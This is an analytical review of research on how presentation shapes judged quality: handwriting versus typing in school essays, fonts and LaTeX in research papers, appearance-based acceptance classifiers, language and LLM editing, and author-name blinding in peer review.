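3. They scored four essays in both formats and discussed why their scores differed.
4. They learned to keep a mental count of mechanical errors while reading carefully.
5. They practised thinking about what had influenced them before settling on a score.

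These raters gave the handwritten essays an average of 15.07 and the typed ones 15.22. The handwriting advantage of 0.47 SD became a typing advantage of 0.06 SD, too small to distinguish from zero. Most of the change came from the typed essays, whose average rose by 1.2 points, while the handwritten average fell by 0.2.

This training is the most successful remedy in the research on typed essays, but the evidence for it is slight. The reported statistics imply a standard error of about 0.47 points, so handwritten essays could still have an advantage of up to about 0.3 SD. That calculation accounts for chance in which essays Russell and Tao used, but not in which raters they trained. With four raters, the choice of raters could matter more, and they do not report choosing them at random. The difference between trained and untrained raters was also statistically significant only for conventions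 and the total, not for topic development, where the unexplained part of the gap lay.

Equal averages don't prove that the trained raters read typed essays more accurately. They knew about the bias and could have guessed that the researchers hoped it would disappear, so they may have added a point or so to anything typed. As with untidy handwriting, a flat bonus would correct the average but not the scores of individual essays. Comparing the gap between handwritten and typed scores for essays with few errors and for essays with many would show whether this happened.

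The trained raters gave identical scores less often than the untrained raters did, but they came within one point of each other more often. Two trained raters gave the same total to only 27 percent of the handwritten essays and 30 percent of the typed ones, compared with 47 and 33 percent for the untrained raters. Training doesn't seem to have made scoring much less consistent overall, but the score of any single essay still depended heavily on who read it.

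Nobody knows which of the five parts produced the effect. The ETS project suggests that awareness alone may not be enough. In its second half, the trainers warned new readers that the two formats make different impressions, used essays in both formats for practice, and checked whether the readers were applying different standards. Farnum, Fowles and colleagues (1992) put the reduction in the gap at about 25 percent in the team's original report, *Will They Think Less of My Handwritten Essay If Others Word Process Theirs?*, and that figure includes any effect of double spacing. Graham and colleagues overstate the reduction when they call it similar to Russell and Tao's result. The ETS researchers recommended adopting the new training and monitoring the gap throughout live scoring, and the monitoring is sensible however well the training works.

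Giving raters typed sample essays might achieve much of the benefit of training with less effort. The samples that Massachusetts supplies to illustrate each score were all handwritten. A typed essay that matches a sample in quality will look worse beside it, because more of its errors are visible. One of the untrained raters told Russell and Tao that seeing samples in both formats would have helped. They could have tested this separately by giving half the raters typed samples and no other training.

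### The script font

Setting the typed essays in a script font also eliminated the gap. They scored 15.75, slightly above the handwritten originals and 1.73 points above the same essays in Times New Roman. Changing the font costs nothing and needs no training, and an exam board that looked only at average scores would probably do it.

Four of the eight raters complained that the script, Lucida Handwriting, was very hard to read. One apologized on the score sheet for being unable to read 15 such papers and added, "The best I can do is scan for predictable features." Two others found careful reading difficult and tended to score on a general impression. The essays in script may have scored well because the raters missed their errors, or because they looked longer in 14-point script than they did in 12-point Times. Sympathy for the writer is a less likely reason, since few teachers would mistake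 Lucida Handwriting for a child's handwriting.

Raters also gave identical totals 55 percent of the time with the script font, more often than with any other version. This agreement coincided with skimming, even though high agreement is usually a sign of good scoring. Perhaps raters who judge by a few obvious features, such as length, tend to notice the same ones.

### German essays that scored higher in type

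Lestari cites seven studies in which handwritten essays scored higher than typed versions of the same work, and two that found no meaningful difference. Canz, Hoffmann and Kania (2020), in *Presentation-mode effects in large-scale writing assessments*, found the opposite in a large German experiment. Intensively trained raters scored the handwritten originals and typed copies of 430 essays by ninth- and tenth-grade students. The typed copies scored about 0.1 scale points higher for content and for style.

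Like Chambers and Cunningham, Canz and colleagues divide by the SD of the differences between the two versions, so their reported effect of 0.21 is not comparable with the 0.48 of the American research. To convert it, multiply by √(2(1 − r)), where r is the correlation between the scores of the two versions. Wolfe and colleagues found correlations of around 0.7. With that value, the German gap is

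0.21 × √(2 × 0.3) = 0.16 SD.

The effect is small, but the sample is several times larger than any in the pooled comparisons, and chance is very unlikely to explain it. A copying penalty can't explain it either, since it would have lowered the typed scores.

Typing makes an essay easier to read, which should raise its score, but it also exposes errors and raises expectations, which may lower it. The net effect could go either way depending on the essays and the raters. Consistent with this, Canz and colleagues found that the gap varied with the quality of the text, its grammatical errors and its genre. Their raters' intensive training may have weakened the bias against typed text and left the advantage of legibility. Expectations may also have changed, since teachers in the 1990s associated typing with final drafts, while later teachers read typed work of every kind. Lestari raises this possibility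 and points out that most of the relevant studies are at least 20 years old.

Marking scanned scripts on a screen is also newer than most of this research, but it probably matters less. Powers and Farnum (1997), in *Effects of Mode of Presentation on Essay Scores*, found no difference in scores between essays read on screen and on paper, and the usual slight advantage for handwritten essays over typed ones.

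### Typing every essay

An exam board can avoid the problem by having every handwritten essay typed before it is scored. Graders then hold students who wrote by hand or on a computer to the same standard, and poor handwriting no longer counts against anyone.

The need is greatest where students choose how to write. In three earlier experiments by Russell and colleagues, students who were used to computers scored between 0.4 and 1 SD higher when they could write on one. These students do their best work in the format that American raters marked down. Yu, Livingston and colleagues (2004) found in *Investigating Differences in Examinee Performance Between Computer-based and Handwritten Essays* that handwritten essays on an ETS test for prospective teachers averaged nearly half an SD higher than those written on computer, even after adjusting for demographic differences. Different people wrote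 the two sets, so it is unclear how much of that gap came from the raters.

Russell and Tao call typing up every essay infeasible for large testing programmes, and Graham and colleagues expect exam boards to resist the expense. Typing does save raters some time on essays that are hard to read, which Canz and colleagues mention as one reason testing programmes consider it. But cheap typing risks introducing errors. Wolfe's copyists added two per paper, and Russell and Tao needed several rounds of checking to avoid that.

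Typing every essay also makes errors easier to see. Students who spell badly might then fall behind classmates whose ideas are no better. Graham and colleagues suggest correcting the errors as well, which makes sense for a history exam but not for a test of writing. If typing lowers the average score by 1.28 points out of 20, as it did in Russell and Tao's second study, an exam board that keeps its old pass mark will fail some students whose handwritten essays would have passed.

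## Typesetting and fonts in the judging of research

Typed pages also differ in font, spacing and general polish. The differences were greater in the 1980s, when most scientists typed their abstracts and a few could produce pages that looked professionally printed. Gideon Koren compared the acceptance rates of the two kinds of abstract at the 1986 meeting of the American Pediatric Society and the Society for Pediatric Research. Outsiders can rarely make this comparison because most societies publish only the abstracts they accept, as Koren explains in *Why You Should Typeset Your Papers*.

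Koren's title gives advice, but a comparison of this kind can't show that typesetting helps. In 1986, making a paper look printed required expensive equipment or a paid service, and research groups that could afford it could also afford larger studies and more experienced staff. Like the careful students who hand in neater essays, these groups would do better even if reviewers ignored appearance.

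Comparing abstracts from the same department would remove much of this problem, though a department might still use its better printer for its best work.

### Abstracts with and without serifs

Serifs are the small strokes at the ends of letters in fonts such as Times New Roman, but not Arial. Kaspar and colleagues (2015), in *A matter of font type*, ran an online experiment in which 188 university students rated scientific abstracts and the research they described. The fonts differed in serifs but not in other important characteristics. Students read faster without serifs but gave higher ratings on every dimension with them. A second study, with 187 participants, also indicated that people liked a text less when it was easier to read.

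This contradicts the simple fluency account, in which text that is easier to read gets better ratings. It also resembles the result for typed school essays, which scored highest in a script font that raters struggled to read.

Familiarity may explain the result better. Many journals print in serif fonts, so an abstract with serifs looks more like published science. If so, the preference should weaken or reverse in fields whose journals use sans-serif fonts, which would be easy to test. The second study weakens one defence of the fluency account, which is that fluency concerns how easy reading feels, and a familiar font might feel comfortable even when it slows people down.

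The first sample consisted of students, so we can infer little from the experiment about expert reviewers. An expert who knows the field has better grounds for judgment than the font, and a referee reads a whole paper instead of an abstract. But experts have seen far more published papers than students have, so they may have firmer expectations of what a good one looks like.

### Word and LaTeX

A trial with economists could provide better evidence. About 90 percent of recent economics working papers are written in LaTeX, according to Toda (2025) in *Econ Journal Watch Should Accept LATEX Submissions*. LaTeX is a typesetting program whose output looks noticeably different from a Microsoft Word document, so a paper in Word stands out.

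James and Kjorstad (2024), in *Factors that influence perception of research quality*, registered a plan to survey roughly 5,000 academic economists. Each would see one of six cover pages, which vary in whether they look like Word or LaTeX and whether they contain spelling or grammar errors. The six are presumably a clean page, one with spelling errors and one with grammar errors, each in both styles. The economists would then rate on a four-point scale how far they agree that the idea is interesting, important, well written, likely to be published and likely to be well cited. They would also rate its overall quality and give a recommendation to an editor.

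James and Kjorstad don't seem to have published any results. They postponed the survey from August 2024 to February 2025, according to the AEA RCT Registry (2025), where the American Economic Association lists planned experiments. In March 2026, the registry still listed the trial as in development.

If the LaTeX pages score higher for interest and importance, the look of a page affects economists' first impression of the idea. If they score higher only for likely publication and citations, the economists may be predicting that other people care about typesetting, or guessing that the author works at a good department. James and Kjorstad also plan to check whether LaTeX users rate Word pages more harshly. A preference found only among LaTeX users would suggest that familiarity explains it, and editors could then expect the bias to depend on which referee they choose.

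A null result would be more informative if more people reply. If a tenth of the 5,000 do, about 250 will see a Word page and 250 a LaTeX page. If half of them agree that the research is good, the 95 percent interval for the difference would extend about 9 percentage points either way, which is narrow enough to rule out a large effect of typesetting. The trial is also meant to test whether LaTeX matters more when there are spelling errors, but the interval for that comparison would extend about 21 points either way, which is too wide to be much use.

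James and Kjorstad plan to re-estimate the effect of spelling errors after dropping people who saw a page with errors but didn't report finding any. This could mislead, because it would leave only attentive readers in one group and all kinds of readers in the other. Suppose half of economists are attentive and approve of 50 percent of papers, while the rest approve of 70 percent. The clean page would get 60 percent approval and the page with errors 50 percent, even if the errors had no effect on anyone. The comparison of everyone assigned to each page avoids this problem.

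Even a clear preference for LaTeX might be a sensible use of evidence, though the argument for this is weak. Gustavii writes in *How to Write and Illustrate a Scientific Paper* that editors know from experience that a poorly prepared manuscript often means poor science. This seems plausible for spelling errors, which a careful author would have caught, but less so for the choice of software. When Knauff and Nejasmic (2014) had 40 researchers prepare scholarly texts in Word or LaTeX, the LaTeX users worked more slowly and made more spelling and typesetting errors. The look of LaTeX is also easy to copy, and *Writing Papers in Economics Using Fake LaTeX* (Irwin, 2019) describes a way to make Word documents look remarkably similar.

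LaTeX typesetting is probably better evidence of where an author trained than of how carefully the author works. A referee who lets it influence their judgment is using a clue to the author's background, which anonymous review is supposed to hide.

### Predicting acceptance from the look of the pages

Computer vision researchers have tried to predict a paper's fate from its appearance alone. The idea began with *Paper Gestalt*, a spoof by the pseudonymous Carven von Bearnensquash. It describes training a classifier on shrunken images of 1,196 papers from leading computer vision conferences and 665 from the workshops held alongside them. The classifier could reject more than half of the workshop papers while also rejecting 15 percent of the conference papers. The spoof includes Maxwell's equations "purely for aesthetic purpose", and the classifier gave the spoof itself an 88.4 percent probability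 of being good.

Huang (2018), in *Deep Paper Gestalt*, repeated the exercise with a neural network and about 7,100 papers. Huang arranged the first eight pages of each paper in a grid and shrank it to 224 by 224 pixels, too small to read. The network classified 92 percent of the 2018 papers correctly, but guessing "conference" every time would have scored 80 percent, because that share of the papers came from the main conference. The network also rated Huang's own paper as bad with 97.4 percent probability, which Huang blamed on its unfilled pages.

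Both classifiers learned from workshop papers in place of rejected ones, because conferences don't usually release the papers they reject. But some of the workshop authors had never submitted to the main conference. The files were also published versions, which may have looked different from the ones reviewers saw.

Even with the right papers, predicting decisions from appearance wouldn't show that appearance swayed reviewers. Huang's network relied on a figure on the first page, detailed tables and a full final page. Authors with more results have more to put in their tables and less trouble filling the space. A classifier could therefore succeed even if every reviewer had read the papers as plain text.

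To include rejected papers, which were missing from earlier data, Konan, Liu and Liu (2026), in *PaperScorer*, trained models on 25,000 submissions to ICLR, a machine learning conference that makes rejected papers public, and on a larger set of preprints. They counted a preprint as rejected if it used a conference's template but never appeared in that conference's proceedings. Half of the papers in each set were accepted, so guessing would score 50 percent. One kind of model received the extracted text and another received images of the pages.

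| What the model received | ICLR | Preprints |
|---|---|---|
| Extracted text | 66.0% | 74.2% |
| Page images | 68.3% | 77.5% |
| All pages shrunk into one image | 66.1% | not tested |

The result from the single shrunken image is the most suggestive. Before any training on decisions, the underlying model could transcribe about 80 percent of the text from full-size pages but only about 30 percent from the shrunken image. Yet shrinking the pages lowered accuracy by just 2.2 points, to the level of the model that received nearly the whole text. The model probably used some visual information, though Konan and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of a page's appearance from that of the words that remained readable.

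The advantage of page images over text doesn't measure reviewers' bias either. The text models received no figures, so the image models may have done better because they could see more of the results. Authors had also revised the ICLR files after reading their reviews, sometimes marking the changes in coloured text. Authors who think they have a chance of acceptance may revise more, in which case the model would be detecting an effect of the reviews.

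Layout could sway reviewers a great deal even though page images improve the prediction only slightly. If attractive layout always came with strong text, page images would add nothing to a prediction that already used the text, however much the layout had swayed the reviewers. Measuring the effect of layout requires changing it while leaving the rest of the paper alone.

### Compulsory templates

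Very little is known about how typesetting affects real referees. Koren's comparison and the ICLR predictions involve real decisions but don't isolate the effect of appearance. The serif experiment does, but it began with students. I suspect fonts matter less to a referee who reads the whole paper than to someone skimming abstracts, but none of these studies tests that.

Many conferences require every author to use the same template, and grant agencies often have font rules for proposals. A strictly enforced template prevents a referee from favouring one font over another and takes authors little effort, so it is a reasonable precaution even if the bias turns out to be small.

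Papers that use the same template still differ visually in many ways that referees can react to. Von Bearnensquash and Huang both used papers that shared a single format, and their classifiers could still tell the groups apart. Konan and colleagues rebuilt their preprints from the source files in each conference's anonymous review style, and page images still predicted decisions better than text did. Authors who can afford a designer for their figures would keep that advantage under any template. The advantage might grow if referees who can no longer compare fonts pay more attention to the figures.

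None of these studies compares reviewing with and without a template, but a conference could do so fairly easily. Typesetting is easier to change than prose, and Konan and colleagues rebuilt tens of thousands of papers automatically. NeurIPS, another machine learning conference, has twice sent the same papers to two separate committees to see how often they agreed. An organiser could repeat that experiment, giving one committee the papers in their authors' own styles and the other the same papers in the template.

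The overall acceptance rate would reveal nothing, because each committee would accept about as many papers as it had room for. The organiser should instead sort the papers by their original style and check whether the plainer ones do better in front of the committee that sees only the template. Konan and colleagues use figures from NeurIPS in which the two committees disagreed about 23 percent of papers. For a group of n papers, the standard error of the difference in acceptance rates is then about

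√(0.23 / n)

With 500 plain papers this is 2.1 percentage points, so the trial could measure the template's effect on them to within about 4 points. If the conference accepts a quarter of its submissions, the trial could detect a typesetting penalty that reduces plain papers' acceptances by a fifth, but it could easily miss a penalty half that size.

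## Language editing and the judged quality of papers

Writing quality can vary even among papers that follow the same conference template. The best evidence on how much good writing improves a paper's judged quality comes from Feld and colleagues, who had 30 economics papers professionally edited. The papers came from 22 PhD students, only four of them native English speakers, who got the editing free for taking part. One editor rearranged the structure, for example by moving parts of the introduction, and another then polished the sentences. Together they spent about six hours on each paper.

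The 18 writing experts, who included copywriters and technical writers, rated the edited versions 0.60 SD better written overall, 0.53 SD easier to read and 0.67 SD freer of mistakes.

The 30 economists also preferred the edited papers, but by a smaller margin. The intervals in the table follow from the published standard errors. The last column reports a test of whether editing helped more when the paper was originally poorly written.

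| Economists' judgment | All papers | 95% interval | Poorly written originals | Well-written originals | p-value of difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of the paper (SD) | +0.20 | 0.02 to 0.39 | +0.29 | +0.12 | 0.41 |
| Quality of the writing (SD) | +0.20 | −0.01 to 0.40 | +0.40 | −0.01 | 0.06 |
| Chance of accepting it for a conference (points) | +8.4 | 3.2 to 13.7 | +11.1 | +5.8 | 0.35 |
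| Chance of publication in a good journal (points) | +4.1 | 0.2 to 7.9 | +5.1 | +3.0 | 0.63 |
| Chance of desk-rejecting it (points) | −5.1 | −11.7 to 1.5 | −6.0 | −4.2 | 0.81 |

Editing did not have a statistically significant effect on desk rejection, which is an editor's decision to turn a paper down without sending it to referees. A fall of as much as 12 points remains possible, so the experiment doesn't show that editing is useless at that stage.

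The conference figure comes from a 0-to-100 percent slider, on which the originals averaged 59 and editing added 8.4 points. Feld and colleagues compare this with the 3.7-point advantage that an editor's former colleagues have in avoiding desk rejection at one economics journal. The comparison is loose, because that journal's editors were making real decisions and these economists had nothing at stake.

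Feld and colleagues also conclude that editing is particularly useful for poorly written papers. This is plausible, and every estimate in the table points that way, but the economists' ratings don't establish it. In the writing experts' ratings, the gain was 1.04 SD for the poorly written papers and 0.17 SD for the others. Regression to the mean probably exaggerates this difference, because the same experts' scores decided which papers counted as poorly written, and only three experts scored each original. It may also have exaggerated the difference in Sweedler-Brown's study of typed essays.

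### Structure and polish

The economists typically spent little more than four minutes on each paper, although the researchers had asked for eight. The editors had concentrated on the title, abstract and introduction, which are probably most of what anyone reads in that time. A referee who reads the whole paper would also see many pages that the editors had barely changed, so the effect on a full referee report is probably smaller.

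The short reading time also makes it hard to say whether the economists rewarded better prose or learned more from the edited papers. Under the editing guideline, which Feld and colleagues excerpt in their working paper, editors had to check that every abstract contained the research question, how the paper answers it and the main findings, so some edited abstracts may have included a result that the original left out. They also had to remove hedges such as "fairly" and "I would argue", and removing these can make a result look firmer than the student intended.

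The researchers could easily have separated these explanations by asking some of the economists to rate the version of each paper that the first editor had reorganised but the second had not yet polished. Those ratings would have let them estimate how much of the 0.20 SD came from structure and how much from polish, although with 30 raters the estimate would have been rough.

Two of the three authors, Lines and Ross, work for Write Limited, which did the editing and received 7,500 New Zealand dollars of the research grant. Feld occasionally works as a freelance language editor, so all three have some interest in finding that editing is worthwhile. They disclosed this, registered the experiment and its sample sizes in advance, and published their data, which left less room than usual to steer the result. An independent replication would still be useful, preferably with more experienced authors,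 since no journal had yet accepted any of these students' papers.

### How much should clarity count?

If clarity is part of a paper's quality, as Feld and colleagues believe, the economists did nothing wrong by rating the edited papers higher, but they may still have raised their ratings by too much. Suppose a rater's overall mark is a weighted average:

overall = (1 − w) × research + w × writing

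Here w is the share of the mark that writing deserves. If editing doesn't change the research, the overall mark should rise by w times the improvement in the writing. The writing experts saw an improvement of 1.22 points on a scale from 0 to 10, and the economists' overall marks rose by 0.4, so w would be about a third, which is high but defensible.

The economists, though, rated the writing only about 0.4 points better. With that figure, w would have to be 1, which would mean the research counted for nothing. More likely, the better writing also raised their opinion of the research, either because they learned more about it or because a clear paper left a good general impression. Both estimates are imprecise, so this is only a hint.

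Asking raters about the research alone is a better way to look for such a spillover. Two smaller experiments did this, with opposite results.

### Prose that is too simple

In *Unintelligible Management Research and Academic Prestige*, Armstrong (1980) rewrote the concluding sections of four management papers, including one of Armstrong's own, in simpler language. Armstrong also wrote more difficult versions of two sections. Thirty-two management professors each read one version of each section and rated the competence of the research from 1 to 7.

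The simplified versions averaged 3.3 and the originals 4.1. More than half of this gap comes from one passage, which lost 1.7 points when simplified, while another lost only 0.1. The versions made harder to read scored slightly below the originals, so Armstrong's conclusion that less readable articles impress professors goes too far.

Armstrong later accepted this. Armstrong (1989), in *Readability and Prestige in Scientific Journals*, proposes that difficult prose helps up to a point, perhaps because very simple writing doesn't look like science, and that further difficulty makes no difference. The preference for abstracts in serif fonts may have a similar cause.

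A threshold would also reconcile Armstrong's result with the later experiment. Economists may welcome an academic paper that is easier to read, but think less of it if it no longer sounds academic. Readability formulas estimate the years of schooling a reader needs from the length of words and sentences. Armstrong's rewriting lowered the passages from about grade 15.5 to grade 9, well below the *Wall Street Journal* at 13. Feld's editors lowered introductions from 15.3 to 14.7. The two experiments used different formulas, but Armstrong's reduction was clearly much larger, at about ten times the size.

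The low ratings may have other causes. Armstrong simplified partly by cutting adverbs and adjectives, which often carry a conclusion's qualifications. The professors also saw only the conclusion, so they had little besides style to judge. With four passages and one rewriter, the experiment is much weaker evidence than the one with 30 papers.

### Non-native English

Politzer-Ahles, Girolamo and Ghali (2020), in *Preliminary evidence of linguistic bias in academic reviewing*, tried to change the grammar of abstracts without making them harder to understand. They had one native Chinese speaker translate four abstracts on speech and language research into Chinese and another translate them back into English, then corrected any changes to the science. They judged the resulting English clearly non-standard but still comprehensible. Scholars who were told nothing about the authors rated the scientific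 quality of each abstract on a five-point scale.

Abstracts in non-standard English got lower ratings, but the result was barely significant (p = 0.048) and is fragile. Of the 102 people who responded, only 53 rated any abstract and 37 rated all four. Because of a mistake in the survey, half of the participants saw only standard English, and only two of the four abstracts appeared in both forms. Only one of those two did clearly worse in non-standard English, and the difference was not significant when the researchers compared just these two abstracts (p = 0.21). The analysis they consider most appropriate did find an effect (p = 0.033), but they chose it after seeing the data. They rightly call their results inconclusive.

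They also made the English worse than that of most non-native authors they had read, so even a solid result would apply more to careless or inexperienced writers than to the typical researcher working in a second language.

There is more evidence from real reviews, but it is harder to interpret. In *You Cannot Sound Like GPT*, Lepp and Smith (2025) analysed 76,453 reviews of papers submitted to the machine learning conference ICLR between 2018 and 2024. Papers with more authors from countries where English is less widely spoken got lower scores and more criticism of their clarity, even when reviewers made similar comments about things such as novelty and accuracy. Lepp and Smith call this bias, but they had no separate measure of how clear the papers were, so some of the criticism may have been accurate.

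The gap shrank only slightly after late 2022, when authors could start using ChatGPT to correct their English, and for most groups the change was not significant. It should have narrowed more if language were the main obstacle. The exception was authors in China, whose papers reviewers no longer scored below the rest. The comparison includes authors who never used ChatGPT, so it could easily miss a benefit to those who did.

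### Prose polished by language models

Language models could make good prose very weak evidence of good research. Suppose half of all submissions are strong, and that 70 percent of the strong papers and 30 percent of the weak ones are well written. A well-written paper then has a 70 percent chance of being strong. If a language model then fixes the prose of half the badly written papers in each group, 85 percent of the strong papers and 65 percent of the weak ones will be well written, and a well-written paper will have only a 57 percent chance of being strong.

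Bad prose is as informative as before, since 30 percent of the papers that are still badly written are strong. The newly polished papers were all badly written to begin with, so only 30 percent of them are strong too. A reviewer who recognises a model's style therefore has the same statistical reason to mark a paper down as reviewers used to have when they noticed grammatical errors.

Lepp and Smith interviewed 14 people involved with ICLR, and several said they took a ChatGPT-like style as a sign that the author was not a native English speaker and thought less of the paper. One of them, realising that errors had once had the same effect, said, "It's damned if you do! Damned if you don't!" The interviewees were volunteers, so the interviews can't show how common this attitude is.

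Among the AI-assisted preprints that Kusumegi and colleagues examined, more complex prose went with a lower chance of publication. The example can't explain this, because if prose had merely stopped being informative, complexity and publication would be unrelated. A likely reason is that more complex prose is a sign that a model wrote more of the text, and that authors who leave more of the writing to a model tend to have weaker papers. AI-assisted abstracts were more complex than others in all three archives studied. The pattern also appeared in referees' scores for 7,243 submissions to ICLR in 2024. But the researchers ran their detector only on abstracts, and it probably missed authors who revised the model's text heavily.

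Editors at the management journal *Organization Science* found something similar when they ran AI-detection software on the abstracts of 6,957 submissions to the journal since 2021 (Gartenberg, Hasan and colleagues, *More Versus Better*, 2026). Submissions rose by 42 percent after ChatGPT's release, and papers with AI writing account for nearly all of the increase. By February 2026, most submissions contained some AI writing, according to Rediff's *AI Impact* (2026).

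Carrigan's *Using LLMs to help you write papers doesn't help you get them published* quotes the editors, who report that desk rejections were nearly 30 percentage points more common when a paper's AI score exceeded 30 percent. Only 3.2 percent of papers scoring above 70 percent received an invitation to revise and resubmit, less than a third of the rate for papers with little AI writing. Papers scoring between 15 and 30 percent did slightly better than average. Light polishing may help a little, but people who write good papers may also be the ones who use these tools sparingly.

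Whether fluent writing still predicts quality depends partly on how researchers measure fluency. Gartenberg and colleagues base their claim that writing quality has declined mainly on a five-year fall of 1.28 SD in Flesch Reading Ease, a formula that rewards short words and short sentences. *Machine Learning Research Has Outpaced Its Communication Norms and NeurIPS Should Act* (2026) compared such formulas with six language models' assessments of conference abstracts from 1987 to 2024. The abstracts became steadily harder to read according to the formulas, but the models' assessments changed little until 2022 and then improved markedly. Polished prose can be full of long words, so a formula may score it poorly even when a reader thinks it is good.

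Readability formulas predicted little about acceptance at ICLR. *What Drives Paper Acceptance?* (2025) reports a correlation between Flesch Reading Ease and acceptance of 0.02 for 2017 to 2023 and −0.09 for 2024 and 2025. Even the stronger correlation accounts for less than 1 percent of the variation in decisions. Accepted papers in the later period tended to have shorter sentences but harder words. In *Large language models reshape the language of science*, Lin, Zhao and colleagues (2025) found the same shift across 21 million abstracts in 2024, and it was strongest among authors in non-English-speaking settings. Perhaps reviewers have come to like this style, or perhaps researchers who write strong papers have adopted it along with everyone else.

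Language editing may sway AI reviewers more than human reviewers. In *LLM-REVal* (2025), having a language model polish 40 percent of a human-written paper raised AI reviewers' average score from 5.69 to 5.94.

### Editing help for authors

Feld and colleagues suggest helping people who struggle with writing, rather than asking referees to ignore bad writing. For example, the American Economic Association could offer free writing courses, and a foundation could pay for language editing in developing countries.

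Language editing works best if it goes only to those who need it. A conference with a fixed number of places can't raise everyone's chances by 8.4 points. Editing only the poorly written papers would gain them about 11 points on the others, while editing every paper would gain them only about 5 (11.1 minus 5.8), and the true figure for that smaller gain could be zero. The grant paid the editors 250 New Zealand dollars per paper, which is affordable for a foundation that supports a few hundred authors but expensive for a conference with thousands of submissions.

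Language models cost far less, but they have not yet produced the same benefit. At *Organization Science*, teams based entirely in non-English-speaking countries were among the heaviest users of AI writing, and it did not improve their results and may have hurt them. One reason could be that models and human editors change prose differently. The editors had a guideline to use simple, familiar words, whereas the AI-assisted abstracts in Kusumegi's data were more complex than the rest. An author could give a model the same guideline, and a repeat of the experiment could include papers edited this way. The human editors also sent each paper back with questions, so the student had to decide what an unclear sentence was meant to say. An author who pastes a draft into a chatbot and accepts the result can skip that step.

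## Author names and institutions in paper review

Changing the author's name on a paper leaves the text unchanged. Experiments with names therefore avoid the main doubt about the editing experiment, which is that the edited papers may have contained more information. Referees see who wrote the paper under single-blind review, while under double-blind review the journal hides the authors' names and institutions from them.

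### One paper under different names

In 2014 and 2015, Kanu Okike and colleagues sent an invented manuscript to 119 reviewers at an orthopaedics journal. Some saw the names of two past presidents of the American Academy of Orthopaedic Surgeons, both from prominent institutions, and the rest saw none. Of the reviewers who saw the names, 87 percent recommended acceptance, compared with 68 percent of those who didn't, according to Medical Xpress' *Single-blind vs double-blind peer review and effect of author prestige* (2016). With groups of 62 and 57 reviewers, the 95 percent confidence interval for this 19-point difference runs from about 4 to 34 points.

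Okike's team had planted five subtle errors in the manuscript. If famous names made reviewers less vigilant, those who saw them should have caught fewer errors. Both groups caught about the same number, but this was less than one error per reviewer, as Okike told Retraction Watch in *Reviewers may rate papers differently when blinded to authors' identities* (2016). That is so few that the experiment could hardly have detected a loss of vigilance. The names did raise the ratings by about 1 point out of 10, and the increase was statistically significant in seven of eight categories. Reviewers who saw the names even rated the methods higher, although both groups read the same methods.

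Nobody in this experiment saw an unknown author's name, so it can't separate the bonus for fame from any penalty for obscurity. *Nobel and novice* (Huber, Inoua and colleagues, 2022) measured both. It used a real finance paper by Vernon Smith, a Nobel laureate in economics with 54,000 citations, and Sabiou Inoua, an early-career researcher with 42 citations. Smith and Inoua work at the same university and also helped to write *Nobel and novice*. The editor of a finance journal invited about 3,300 researchers to review the paper, which Smith and Inoua had kept offline so that nobody could look it up. In the three conditions below, the invitation named no author, and the manuscript showed Inoua's name, no name or Smith's name.

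| Name on the manuscript | Reports | Reject | Major revision | Minor revision | Accept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inoua | 101 | 65% | 25% | 8% | 2% |
| None | 110 | 48% | 28% | 22% | 2% |
| Smith | 102 | 23% | 19% | 38% | 21% |

If an editor compared a randomly drawn report on Smith's version with one on Inoua's, and tossed a coin when the recommendations matched, Smith's version would come out ahead 78 percent of the time. By Coe's conversion, that is an effect of about 1.1 standard deviations, roughly as large as the penalty for poor handwriting in schoolchildren's essays. About two thirds of the effect is a bonus for Smith, and the rest is a penalty for Inoua.

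Smith's name also made reviewers more inclined to agree that the data supported the conclusions and that the figures and tables were appropriate, both of which they could check for themselves. Perhaps they found the paper hard to judge and relied on their expectations, as the raters of barely legible essays seem to have done.

Unknown authors may suffer less in ordinary single-blind review than the table suggests, because reviewers there usually see the author's name before they agree to review. In two further conditions, Huber and colleagues also put the name in the invitation. People who knew the paper was Inoua's when they agreed to review it judged it less harshly than those who found out later. With reviewers self-selected in this way, Inoua's disadvantage compared with anonymous review was no longer statistically significant, but Smith's advantage remained. Of the people who replied,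 39 percent agreed to review when the invitation named Smith, compared with 31 percent when it named no author.

The experiment used a single paper and an extreme contrast in fame. Most authors competing for space in a journal differ much less in fame than Smith and Inoua do.

### Institutions and countries

*Effect of blinded peer review on abstract acceptance* (2006) reports a much larger comparison, though not a randomised one. It compares acceptance rates for the American Heart Association's annual meeting, which received about 13,500 abstracts a year. Reviewers saw authors' names and institutions in 2000 and 2001, but not from 2002 to 2004.

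| Source of the abstract | Open review | Blinded review |
|---|---|---|
| Highly prestigious US academic institutions | 51.3% | 38.8% |
| Non-prestigious US academic institutions | 32.6% | 29.0% |
| United States, all abstracts | 40.8% | 33.4% |
| Other countries | 22.6% | 23.7% |

The gap between the two groups of US institutions fell from 18.7 to 9.8 percentage points. Blinding is the obvious explanation, but other changes around 2002 could have contributed. For example, if leading laboratories had begun sending their best work to another meeting, their acceptance rate would have fallen with or without blinding.

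Besides introducing blinding, the association seems to have accepted a smaller share of abstracts in the blinded years or received a different mix of them. The US acceptance rate fell by 7.4 points, while the rate for other countries rose by only 1.1. With a constant US share of submissions, these changes would cancel out only if that share were about an eighth, which seems far too low for an American society.

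But a stricter cutoff alone can't explain the smaller gap. If scores follow a normal distribution, acceptance rates of 51.3 and 32.6 percent put the two groups' averages 0.48 SD apart. The later rates put them 0.27 SD apart, and this measure doesn't depend on the cutoff. A change in the quality of each group's submissions could still explain the smaller gap. The association could have ruled that out by randomly choosing half of each year's abstracts for blinded review, so that both halves faced the same reviewers and priorities.

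The journal *Functional Ecology* ran a trial with 1,432 real manuscripts, showing reviewers the authors' names on some and hiding them on others. Fox and colleagues report in *Double-blind peer review affects reviewer ratings and editor decisions* (2023) that when reviewers saw the names, papers from countries that were richer and had more English speakers did much better than others. When reviewers didn't see the names, the groups did about equally well. Hiding names didn't change the gap between male and female authors.

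This trial has weaknesses too. Hilda Bastian points out in *Unpacking the Biggest Trial Yet of Naming Authors in Peer Review* (PLOS Blogs) that its main analyses count two decisions as success: an invitation to revise, and a rejection that allows a new submission. For one of the prestige comparisons, the result was no longer significant when only invitations to revise counted. Bastian also lists ten randomised trials of hiding names and notes that most showed no effect. But several of them tested whether blinding improves review quality. A trial can also find no average effect on acceptance if blinding helps some authors as much as it hurts others.

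The best evidence that institutions matter little comes from Nielsen, Baker and colleagues (2021), in *Weak evidence of country- and institution-related status bias in the peer review*. They asked 4,147 scientists in six disciplines to rate abstracts while varying the author's country and university, and found only weak signs of bias. This need not conflict with the finance experiment, because a university's name is a vague clue about any one of its researchers, whereas most people in finance who recognise Smith's name also know Smith's work.

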